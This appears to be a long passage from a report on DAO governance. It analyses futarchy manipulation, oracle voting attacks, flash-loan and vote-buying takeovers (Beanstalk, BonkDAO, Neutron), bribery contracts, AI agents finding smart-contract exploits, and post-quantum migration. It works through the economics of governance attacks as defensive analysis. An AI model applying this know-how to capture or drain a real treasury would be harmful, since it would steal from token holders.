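*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) works out when such an attack would pay. A proposer asks a DAO to spend $1 million on consulting it doesn't need. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if the DAO paid and $1.00 if it didn't. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02, losing 4 cents on every token bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, holding the price costs $400,000 and the proposer still makes $600,000. Those traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to remove the profit.

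One reply to the post calls this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. If a DAO approved one such payment, holders would expect more of them and cut their valuation of the token by much more than the payment. If they valued it at $0.90, for example, the attack would fail because the proposer would lose 12 cents a token, or $1.2 million on 10 million tokens.

Threats are harder to deal with. A company that supplies a DAO with an essential service could propose that the DAO pay far more than the service is worth, and threaten to withdraw it if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the fail price, and the proposal passes because paying really is better than losing the service. The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals before trading starts, although the reviewers could block honest proposals or let through their own. Hanson would also subsidise trading to give more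 people a reason to study each proposal. MetaDAO has moved in that direction by reserving part of new projects' trading funds for their decision markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

### Ruling on what happened

MetaDAO doesn't need anyone to judge whether a proposal worked, because its traders end up with tokens or dollars as soon as the decision is made. Most other goals require someone to judge the result. If a community bet on whether a rule would reduce serious accidents involving AI, someone would have to decide which accidents were serious and whether AI had caused them.

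Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, hands many such questions to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on disputed facts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. After an event, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the outcome stands. Anyone who objects must put up an equal bond, and the question then goes to a final vote by UMA holders who have staked their tokens.

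In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed settling it as "Yes" when no qualifying deal existed. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters accepted it, so traders who had correctly bet "No" lost even though the facts were public. Polymarket called this an unprecedented governance attack by a large UMA holder.

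More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues observed arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. In 24 of the 3,029 challenged markets they examined, or under 1 per cent, the possible gain from a false result exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. But the danger grows with the amount of money bet, so it is greatest in the markets where people would most want a correct result.

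Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who puts up a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of voters who backed a false result. This would bring back a central authority, although only for contested cases. It also wouldn't help when the question is unclear, because reviewers cannot fairly punish voters for a wrong answer if there is no single right one. Polymarket's traders have fought over whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted as a suit, and whether a company's sale of bitcoin before a deadline counted if the company announced it afterwards.

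### Bets on catastrophe

Suppose a DAO has to decide whether to release a powerful AI model. Traders think release has a 90 per cent chance of raising the DAO's token from $1.00 to $1.50, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the financial system. In the disaster, pass tokens and pass dollars would both be worthless, so no trader can gain by taking it into account. The pass price would settle near $1.50, about 50 per cent above the fail price, and the software would approve the release.

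A direct bet on the disaster wouldn't work any better. Someone who puts its chance at 10 per cent would normally pay up to 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. But they wouldn't pay that much for money they could never collect or spend, so the contract would sell for almost nothing however worried people were.

Traders could instead bet on smaller harms that they would survive, such as how many hospitals lose their computer systems to AI-assisted attacks in the next six months. The winners could collect, and a rising forecast might be a useful warning. But smaller harms may be a poor guide to the chance of a very large one, and a trader who expects no trouble until the disaster would still have no way to bet on it.

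## How votes are bought, captured or hacked

The large UMA holder who settled a Polymarket question wrongly did it by owning enough tokens, without breaking any software. An attacker can take a DAO's treasury the same way whenever the votes that control it cost less than the money in it. Attackers can also borrow votes or pay other people for theirs, and a flaw in the code or the cryptography can make the vote irrelevant.

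### When an attack pays

Someone who wants to empty a treasury can buy enough tokens to pass a proposal, take the money and sell the tokens again. The attack pays when

*V* > *C* − *R*

where *V* is the value the proposal can take, *C* is the cost of acquiring the votes and *R* is what the attacker gets back by reselling them.

Suppose a treasury holds $50 million in dollar-backed tokens, the quorum is 4 million votes in favour, and the governance token trades at $2. Buying enough tokens to meet the quorum would cost $8 million at that price, but the purchases would push the price up, so suppose the attacker pays $3 on average, or $12 million in total. The theft then crashes the token's price, and the attacker resells at 20 cents for $800,000. After the net cost of $11.2 million for the votes, the attacker's profit is $38.8 million. Even if the tokens became worthless, the attacker could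 pay up to $12.50 each before losing money.

This assumes that nobody votes against. If opponents cast 10 million votes, the attacker needs slightly more than that, and at the same prices the profit falls to about $22 million. Opponents would have to cast almost 18 million votes to make the attack unprofitable. Few DAOs can count on that, because turnout is usually low. A treasury held in the DAO's own token is a little safer, because the theft reduces the value of what the thief takes.

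A quorum set as a number of tokens gets cheaper to buy as the token loses value. A DAO that has lost most of its voters has to choose between a quorum it can't reach and one that an outsider could buy cheaply. Abracadabra, a lending project that once held over $6 billion, voted in October 2026 to wind itself down. The vote passed on the second attempt, after the project cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, which were worth about $26,000, according to Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*.

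### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

The cheapest way to acquire votes is to borrow them for a few seconds with a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

Beanstalk issued a token that was meant to stay worth $1. It gave votes to people who deposited assets with it, and counted those votes at the moment of the decision. A proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day. On 16 April 2022 an attacker posted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's assets. The next day, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the contracts and repaid the loan. The attacker paid only the loan fee for the votes and came away with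 about $76 million. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

A snapshot of balances taken before the loan would have stopped this. Requiring the vote and its execution to happen in separate transactions would also have worked, because the attacker would have had to repay the loan in between.

A snapshot doesn't stop someone from voting with tokens borrowed through an ordinary loan. At 10 per cent annual interest, borrowing $8 million worth of tokens costs about $2,200 a day, and the loan only has to cover the moment of the snapshot. But the borrower must put up collateral worth more than the loan, which limits this method to people who are already rich.

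### Buying control

Someone took over Build Finance, a DAO that funded new projects, by accumulating its tokens. In February 2022 the buyer proposed to take control of issuing new tokens. Members defeated the first attempt, but a second one passed. The buyer then created over a billion tokens, sold what the DAO owned and made about 160 ether, or $470,000. A veto would have stopped the takeover, and it might also have failed if a few more members had paid attention to the second vote as they had to the first.

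A dispute at the lending service Compound in 2024 is harder to classify. A trader known as Humpy and an allied group, the Golden Boys, wanted the DAO to put 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had created. After two failed attempts, the proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Critics called it an attack on the treasury, but nobody had broken a rule, and Humpy's side said it was an investment that would earn Compound a return. It won by about 48,600 votes, worth some $2.3 million, so one more large delegate voting against it could have reversed the result.

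During the timelock, Humpy agreed to drop the proposal, so the tokens never left the treasury. Compound's side offered to develop a scheme that would pay token holders a share of Compound's income. The delay gave the losing side time to bargain, though Humpy had already won the vote.

### The BonkDAO vote

The July 2026 attack on BonkDAO, which manages funds for the joke cryptocurrency BONK, followed the formula almost exactly. According to Halborn's *Explained*, a proposal submitted on 30 June was presented as a plan to reward people who voted yes, but it also contained a clause that would send 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury to the attacker. Passing it required votes equal to about 1 per cent of all BONK, and the attacker bought that much BONK on two exchanges for about $4.4 million.

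The BonkDAO proposal received 882.38 billion votes, just over the quorum of 879.95 billion. Seven wallets took part, and more than 18,000 eligible members did not vote. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) found that the transaction that closed the vote on 6 July also moved about $21.2 million, because the DAO had set its timelock to zero seconds.

The tokens bought for the vote also kept most of their value. BONK's price had fallen only about 7 per cent by that evening, according to *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (Antipov, 2026). At that price the attacker could have resold $4.4 million worth of tokens at a loss of about $300,000, although selling so many at once would have pushed the price lower. The larger risk was getting caught. BonkDAO traced the exchange wallets used for the purchases and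 passed the details to the police.

A balance snapshot does not stop someone who buys tokens early and is willing to hold them for a week. Members had six days to read the proposal. A delay after the vote would have given them longer, but someone would also have needed the power to cancel the proposal. QuillAudits blames the missing delay, the lack of a second approval and a quorum that cost less to buy than the treasury was worth.

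Smaller DAOs have been even cheaper to capture. In August 2026 an attacker spent about $951 on votes that controlled $8.5 million at the lending company Term Labs, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). We know about these cases because the attacks succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often attacks fail. They do show that a public record and correctly working code don't protect a DAO when its voting rules let a thief win the vote. Fritsch, Heimbach and colleagues reviewed past, theoretical and narrowly prevented attacks on DAOs and found that many of the attacks rely on the human side of governance.

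### Bribes and public ballots

A briber can buy votes without owning any tokens. If the DAO with the $50 million treasury has 100 million tokens outstanding, losing the treasury would cost holders about 50 cents a token, or $500 for someone with a thousand of them. If that holder thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that their vote will decide the result, selling it costs them only about $5 in expected losses. Each holder can therefore expect to gain by accepting $10, but if enough of them do, together they lose the $50 million.

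In most national elections a vote buyer can't check how the seller voted. An on-chain ballot is public, so the buyer can lock the bribe in a smart contract that pays any address recorded as voting yes. Neither has to trust the other, because the voter knows the money is there and the buyer pays only for votes cast.

The buyer may not have to pay. Suppose the contract promises $10 to each yes voter, but only if the proposal fails. Someone who doubts that their vote will change the result should vote yes, since they gain $10 if the proposal fails and lose nothing extra if it passes. If enough people reason this way, the proposal passes and the buyer owes nothing. The buyer still has to lock up enough money to make the promise believable, and voters who see the trick can refuse to take part.

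Some DAOs treat paid voting as normal business. Curve's voters decide which trading pools receive newly issued tokens, and projects that want those tokens pay them through marketplaces such as Votium. Defenders of these markets argue that the payments are open to everyone, that small holders earn something from votes they would otherwise waste, and that the projects willing to pay the most are often the ones that will make the most use of the tokens. This argument is reasonable when the vote only divides up a subsidy, but much weaker when the buyer wants something that harms the other members, because the price of a vote doesn't include that harm.

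Renting votes can cost far less than buying tokens. In 2025 someone used LobbyFi, a service that sells the use of delegated votes, to influence a committee election at Arbitrum's DAO. The buyer paid 5 ether, or about $10,000, to direct votes attached to some 19 million tokens worth about $6 million. In many DAOs one delegate can meet the quorum alone, so a private payment to that delegate could be enough to sway a vote.

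### What snapshots and delays cost

Snapshots stop attackers from voting with flash-loaned tokens, but they also set who can vote before most members know anything is wrong. At Uniswap, a holder who hasn't delegated before the snapshot can't vote against a malicious proposal, however many tokens they own. Someone who sells their tokens just after the snapshot can still vote, even though they no longer have a stake in the result.

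Without one, an attacker can appear at the last minute. Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had put it into long-term maintenance, let token holders vote on the contracts of two applications holding about $9.3 million. In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,199 on tokens and staked them 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). That October, an attacker won control of the lending service Hifi Finance in a last-minute ballot and moved about $1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). Extending the vote after a late surge would give opponents time to respond, but it would slow every contested decision.

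A timelock delays a passed proposal from taking effect, which leaves time to react even if the vote was rigged. BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* describes an attack on a small DAO that had no timelock. The attacker bought over half of the DAO's 16,384 tokens, then created, passed and carried out a proposal in a single transaction. The proposal issued 10 billion new tokens, which the attacker swapped for about $1.58 million in ether. A two-day delay would have let other people take their money out of the trading pool first. However, a timelock also delays honest emergency repairs.

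Delays also help only if somebody is watching. In August 2026 the exchange Binance said it had helped stop a proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours left (Faridi 2026, in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). The DAO was lucky that a large company noticed, though this is Binance's own account.

### What a veto costs

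A veto can stop a bought vote when all other defences have failed, but it has to work nearly every time to deter attackers. In the example above, an attacker who succeeds makes $38.8 million. One who is vetoed can probably resell the tokens for about the $8 million they were originally worth, and so loses $4 million. The attack is therefore profitable on average if its chance of success is above about 9 per cent. A council that blocked four attempts out of five would save most of the money, but attackers could still expect to profit.

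Whoever holds the veto also decides which votes count, so the DAO needs a rule for telling an attack from an unpopular majority. The Compound dispute shows how difficult that can be. A council that can cancel only proposals that take treasury funds has less discretion than one that can cancel anything, but at Compound it would still have had to decide whether Humpy's investment was theft.

The response to the Neutron attack shows how much power a small group can exercise in an emergency. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that Neutron stopped first, trapping an estimated $5 million. Validators on Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain to which the attacker had moved some of the money, then halted their own chain for over 24 hours. They moved more than a million of its coins from the attacker's address into a wallet controlled by a group of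 validator companies (White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*). The attacker kept about $1.8 million. Most victims would welcome the seizure, but validators could use the same power to take any user's coins.

The dataset *Legitimate Overrides* gives limited support to the case for emergency powers. It counts 137 interventions between 2016 and 2026 that prevented an estimated $2.51 billion in losses. It also lists 705 exploits that cost $78.81 billion, about 31 times the amount saved. Estimates of prevented losses are uncertain because nobody knows how much a thief would have taken and sold.

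Emergency keys are also a target for thieves. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) traces a theft from the trading service Drift to compromised administrative rights. Spreading the keys among more people makes such a theft harder, but collecting the signatures for a veto then takes longer.

### What a secret ballot costs

Secret ballots discourage bribery, because a buyer who can't check a vote has little reason to pay for it. Some DAOs encrypt votes only until the poll closes. That stops people from being swayed by early results, but a buyer can still check the votes afterwards, so votes have to stay secret permanently to discourage bribery.

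MACI, a system that grew out of a 2019 proposal by Buterin, tries to provide this. Voters send encrypted ballots to a coordinator and can secretly replace the key they vote with. A voter can show a buyer one ballot and cancel it with another that the buyer can't read. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct, so the coordinator can't change the totals. But the coordinator can see how people voted, and could tell a briber. Splitting the job among several organisations reduces this risk as long as they don't all collude.

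Even with perfect encryption, the totals in a token vote leak information about how people voted. If a delegate holds 12 million votes and a proposal receives 9 million in favour, that delegate cannot have cast them all for it. With seven voters, as at BonkDAO, the totals might reveal nearly everything about how each one voted.

Secrecy also makes delegates less accountable, since the people who lent them votes can't see how the delegates voted. A DAO could keep delegates' votes public and hide only those of ordinary holders, but delegates are usually the voters most worth bribing. Secrecy also doesn't stop a seller from handing over control of the key itself. In 2018 Philip Daian and colleagues described vote-buying schemes they called "dark DAOs". In one design, sellers put their keys in a trusted execution environment, isolated hardware that can prove which code it is running, so that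 the buyer controls the vote but can't steal the coins.

### Flaws in the code

A bug in the contract that holds a treasury can let attackers steal from it even when the vote is honest, as happened with The DAO. Attackers can read most contracts' code, test an attack on a private copy of the blockchain, and steal the funds as soon as it works.

AI is making that search cheaper. Allen and colleagues judge that AI methods for finding faulty contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data, but many of those methods are older and simpler than today's language models. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic tested AI agents on simulated copies of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited. Together, ten models produced working attacks on just over half of the contracts. Two of the models then examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new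 flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of those two models cost $3,476.

Breaking even is a modest result, but models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first restrict the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). That threshold covers software in general, so it doesn't measure how well Astra attacks smart contracts. Still, contracts are an obvious target because their code is public and a successful attack can earn money.

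Auditors can use the same models, and a developer who checks a contract before launch has the first chance to find a flaw. After launch, the attacker has the advantage. An attack takes one transaction, while a DAO may have to hold a vote before changing its code, and some contracts can't be changed at all. Defenders are also short of money. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, reports that a group that helps projects deal with attacks is struggling to raise funds during an unprecedented run of incidents.

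Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw. When Cosmos Labs learned of a critical vulnerability in Cosmos Hub in late November 2026, it asked all validators to stop. It planned to release the repaired software only after validators with at least 67 per cent of the voting power had stopped, and to restart the chain eight hours later, according to a notice from the validator company Figment (Pingoru's *Figment* (2026)). Validators therefore had to shut down the network before they could examine the flaw.

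### Weaknesses in cryptography

Every on-chain vote, treasury payment and veto also depends on digital signatures. Someone who could forge them could vote and spend in other people's names, whatever the DAO's rules.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithms. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by the American standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current signatures if they became powerful enough. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography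 research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The statement does not mention blockchains or establish whether the weaknesses affect their signatures. The companies are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it is awkward for communities that settle technical questions by public argument, because their developers can't examine the evidence.

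Newer signature methods can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for such discoveries, because the world is still choosing its new methods. A blockchain that switched early to one that proved weak would have to persuade everyone to move again.

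### Replacing a blockchain's signatures

Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company can do that by instructing its staff, but a blockchain's developers have to agree on a replacement, node operators have to install it, and then coin owners have to move their coins to new addresses. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum had completed that change when the companies announced this.

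Bitcoin's most developed proposal for resisting quantum attacks, BIP-360, entered the official collection as a draft in February 2026. It would create a type of address that keeps public keys hidden until the owner spends the coins, leaving a slow attacker less time to derive the private key. Adding post-quantum signatures would require a further change. Signatures under one NIST standard, ML-DSA, take up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the newer kind Bitcoin uses now. Each block could therefore hold far fewer payments unless blocks grew, and that could reopen the block-size dispute.

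It is harder to decide what to do about coins that nobody moves, including those of owners who have died or lost their keys. Estimates of the share of bitcoin whose public keys are already visible range from about a quarter to a third. In 2025 Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network first refuse new payments to old addresses and, two years later, refuse the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still there. Supporters argue that whoever first learns to forge signatures would otherwise take those coins and probably sell them. Opponents call the proposal confiscation. The argument resembles the one over The DAO, except that this time the owners would have done nothing wrong and no theft would have happened yet.

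Ethereum's regular hard forks make it easier to move to post-quantum cryptography, but it has more to replace. The Ethereum Foundation set up a post-quantum team in January 2026. The following month Buterin published a plan covering validator and ordinary account signatures, the method nodes use to check bulk data, and the zero-knowledge proofs some applications use. Accounts that run as smart contracts can already be programmed to accept other kinds of signature, although checking them uses more gas. Most of the other changes have to wait for upgrades after Glamsterdam.

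## How good are the decisions?

A DAO that keeps out thieves and vote buyers can still decide badly. Suppose a community votes to let its chatbot give medical advice. We could judge that decision by whether voters were right about how often the chatbot makes dangerous mistakes, whether the result matches what most members want, and whether patients end up better off. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. For instance, members could get the policy they wanted, but want it only because they had misjudged the chatbot.

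Researchers have a well-developed theory of how groups get facts right and plenty of data on how DAO members vote, but much less evidence about the results of their decisions.

### When a crowd beats an individual

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how a crowd can be more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If three voters each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, the chance that all three do is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

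*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. At 60 per cent each, 11 voters reach about 75 per cent and 101 voters reach about 98.

This works only if the voters have equal votes, judge independently and are each right more than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

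If one holder has most of the votes, the group goes back to being right 60 per cent of the time, because nobody else's judgement counts. A holder with less than half the votes can have the same effect. The largest delegate in the median DAO has 42 per cent of the delegated votes. If 58 other voters had 1 per cent each, that delegate would need only nine of them to agree, which would almost always happen by chance. The group would then be right about 60 per cent of the time.

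Unequal votes can be justified because some people know more than others. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) uses an established result that a group of independent voters is most often right if each vote is weighted by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time should then have about 5.4 times the votes of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, and someone who is guessing should have none. Allocating votes by token holdings would produce these weights only by coincidence.

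Large holders have more reason to study a proposal, but they can have too many votes. In one of Strnad's examples, 3,000 small holders have one token each and are right 52.5 per cent of the time. A large holder with 27,000 tokens is right 73.1 per cent of the time and decides every vote. If the large holder voted with only ten tokens and abstained with the rest, the group would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Strnad considers this kind of partial abstention the most promising method he examined. It relies on holders knowing how reliable they are and wanting the group to be right, so it does not protect against a holder who wants to empty the treasury.

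Independence matters as much as equality. If the 3,000 small holders all copied the same online post, they would outvote the better-informed holder's ten votes, and the group's accuracy would fall to that of a single small holder, 52.5 per cent. Eleven people copying the post would be enough to outvote the better-informed holder.

Higher turnout can also make decisions worse. If three experts are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Adding two people who guess, with equal votes, lowers that to 91.8 per cent. Low turnout in DAOs may therefore do little harm when the people who stay away know nothing about the question. But some stay away because their few tokens won't change the result, and they may know things that the large holders don't, especially if they use the DAO's service every day.

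### When delegation helps

Delegation works well when most people are guessing and can tell who isn't. If ten people guess and an eleventh is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right only about 60 per cent of the time. If the ten delegate to the eleventh, the group is right 90 per cent of the time, as it would be if they abstained.

Delegation works badly when the people giving up their votes each know a little. If Strnad's 3,000 small holders all delegated to the group's most accurate voter, they would discard 3,000 separate pieces of information. The group would then be right 73.1 per cent of the time, when it could have been right 99.7 per cent of the time.

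People seem to delegate their votes too often. *Liquid democracy* lets voters delegate on any question and take their votes back at any time, much as DAOs do. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) tested it in two experiments. In the first, participants knew how likely they and the experts were to be right, and could pass their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In the second, they did a perceptual task without knowing anyone's exact chance of success, and the best performers in trial rounds served as the experts. In both experiments, groups were right most often when everybody voted and almost as often when people could abstain. They did worse when people could delegate, even though the experts were better informed. In the first experiment, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have.

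These were small groups doing artificial tasks. But an ordinary holder may be unable to judge a smart contract at all, and the case for following an expert is then much stronger.

Some designs limit the damage. Holders could split their votes among several delegates who use different sources of information, though most DAOs' software doesn't allow this. A DAO could also cap the number of votes a delegate may hold. Strnad cites a cap devised by Kahng and colleagues that avoids the worst losses, but it is so strict that a delegate could hold only a handful of votes even if millions were available. Large investors can also spread their votes by lending them, as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has done with universities, non-profit groups and start-ups. Strnad thinks such a programme could produce very good decisions if the delegates are truly independent. However, delegates who hope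 to keep the votes may hesitate to oppose the firm.

### Token votes on matters of fact

Most DAO proposals have no answer that researchers can check later. The oracle UMA is an exception, because its token holders vote on what has happened in the world. They rarely need to vote, because few proposed answers are disputed. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share at about 1.5 per cent. UMA's overall record therefore consists mostly of unchallenged answers, and is weak evidence of how well its voters judge difficult cases.

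Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five AI models to answer 259 disputed questions from the betting site Polymarket, using only information available before UMA decided each one. The best model agreed with UMA on 232 of them, or 89.6 per cent, so many of the questions probably had an answer that a careful outsider could find. But Wen and colleagues treated UMA's decisions as correct, so their figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. The model and UMA's voters could have made the same mistakes, and the comparison can't show who was right about the other 27.

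Some disputes have no right answer. Traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Zelensky would wear a suit, and the dispute was about what "suit" meant, so adding voters could not have made UMA's answer of "No" more accurate.

UMA's rules also weaken the independence that the jury theorem requires. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty, so each has a reason to predict how the others will vote. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, explains that this usually produces true answers because the truth is the obvious answer to expect from other voters. But if voters think a few large holders will back a false answer, their safest choice is to vote the same way. The review found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes, and that 13 together had more than the 65 per cent needed to settle a question.

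The main deterrent is that a false verdict could damage confidence in UMA and lower its token's value. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker could win on a particular bet, and that it does not repay the traders who were cheated.

### Near-unanimous votes

At first sight, high approval rates seem to show that decisions reflect what members want. Proposals at the lending service Compound received an average of 88.6 per cent of the votes, and a median of 97.7 per cent, according to work by Messias and others cited in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026). On three early DAO platforms, between about 75 and 90 per cent of proposals passed.

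Such one-sided results may arise because unpopular ideas usually fail on the forum, where authors can revise or abandon them before a formal vote. Fewer than one in ten of Uniswap's proposal threads led to a binding vote. A high approval rate may mean that the early discussion worked, but it could also mean that a few prominent members blocked ideas that others would have supported. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which happened, because they include only the proposals that survived the forum.

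Near-unanimity among voters is also weak evidence of what non-voters think. In the median DAO on Tally, holders vote with only about 4.3 per cent of tokens. If 97.7 per cent of those votes were in favour, holders of 4.2 per cent of all tokens would have approved the proposal.

### The author's advantage

Balietti and colleagues examined 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, the off-chain voting site, from October 2020 to November 2023. On average, the first option on the ballot received 70 per cent of the voting power. But that option is often "yes", and it is usually the one the proposal's author voted for. To separate these effects, the researchers used a statistical model that controlled for the number of options, the voting system and lasting differences between DAOs.

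| Feature of the option | Difference in its share of the voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | +58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal | +27.1 percentage points |
| It is listed first instead of second | +7.7 percentage points |

These figures are associations, so they don't show that an author's support caused other people to vote the same way. Authors may propose what members already want. In proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first 54 per cent of the time, so most authors weren't joining a majority they could already see. They could still have learned from the forum what others preferred.

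Part of the advantage comes from the proposal author's tokens. Among proposals where both the author and other people voted, the option the author chose had an advantage of 45.6 percentage points. Without the author's votes, the advantage was 29.7 points, so the author's tokens accounted for about a third of it. The rest may come from voters who trust the author or copy an early vote, or from proposals that were good. Placement on the ballot also seems to matter. Without the author's votes, the advantage was 42.4 points when the author's choice was at the top and 17.6 points when it was lower.

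Proposals that hardly anyone voted on also account for part of the 58.8-point figure. If the author is the only voter, the author's choice gets 100 per cent of the vote without influencing anybody. When Balietti and colleagues excluded proposals with fewer than two votes, the author's advantage fell to 39.7 points. In the largest financial DAOs it was between 27 and 33 points, perhaps because voters with more at stake are more likely to study a proposal themselves. Options that approved a proposal had a larger advantage in those DAOs, at 45 to 52 points, possibly because proposals were screened more strictly before the vote.

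Balietti and colleagues suggest publishing how much of the result came from the proposal's author, shuffling the options when their order has no meaning, and hiding the running total until voting closes. The first two would take almost no effort. Hiding the total would make it harder for voters to follow the crowd, but also harder for them to notice a large token holder pushing through a malicious proposal in time to vote against it.

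### Would absent members have chosen differently?

A small turnout can produce the same result as a full one if the people who vote resemble those who don't. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) tested how far delegation can make up for missing voters, using records of public budget votes and a survey on policy questions. When delegates voted according to their own preferences, delegation brought the typical budget result no closer to what the full electorate would have chosen. On the survey, accuracy fell by 3 per cent, or one more wrong result out of 34 policy questions.

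Delegates did better when their supporters held a small election to decide how the delegate should vote. In the three budget elections where abstention had distorted the result most, this raised accuracy by about 10 per cent. Where abstainers had much the same preferences as voters, delegation had nothing to correct.

Voters probably represent the membership less well in a DAO than in a town, because DAO voters tend to be large holders and professional delegates, while many of those who don't vote are small holders or customers of an exchange. Messias and Ide concluded that many holders delegate to people who don't share their priorities, though they inferred those priorities from forum posts. A DAO could get more direct evidence by polling a random sample of token holders on proposals it had just decided. It would also have to choose whether to count the answers by person or by token, since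 the two counts could lead to opposite conclusions about what members want.

### Results and token prices

Madhwal and colleagues found little sign that well-governed DAOs earn better returns for their token holders. Across 27 DAOs and 1,108 monthly returns, changes in the price of bitcoin explained 25.9 per cent of the variation in token returns. Adding the concentration of votes and the number of delegates raised that to only 26.2 per cent. In a simpler comparison of 43 DAOs, average returns were not clearly better or worse where votes were more concentrated.

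They also looked at token prices around 1,806 completed votes in 35 DAOs. Over the 11 days centred on the end of a vote, a DAO's token did about 1.7 per cent worse against bitcoin than it normally did. But many of those periods overlapped, so a single bad week could count several times. With the overlaps removed, the estimate was about 1.5 per cent, which chance could easily explain.

This is weak evidence that governance makes no difference. Madhwal and colleagues measured voting power once, in October 2026, while the returns went back to 2021, when the same DAOs may have had different delegates. The samples were also small. And a well-run DAO's token will not necessarily keep rising faster than others, because once traders know how good the governance is, they pay more for the token, and anyone who buys at the higher price can expect only an ordinary return.

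Token price has a deeper problem as a standard for judging decisions, though Strnad defends it for what he calls economic DAOs, whose token value reflects the value of the whole project. He argues that buyers who care about something besides profit, such as members' right to take part, will pay more for a DAO that provides it. He has also proposed letting outsiders bid for temporary control of a DAO by promising to raise its token price. They would put down a deposit and lose it if the price fell.

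That argument is reasonable for a lending service whose decisions affect mainly its investors and users. But the token price reflects a value only to the extent that buyers will pay for it, and it leaves out harm to people who own no tokens. The price also depends on expectations, so it can rise after a popular announcement long before anyone knows whether the policy works.

A fairer test is to state in advance what a decision should achieve and then measure whether it did. Optimism did this when it compared its grants committee with a betting market, although rising cryptocurrency prices made the result harder to interpret. Most DAO decisions have no recorded goal to check the outcome against.

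### Boards, expert panels and citizens' assemblies

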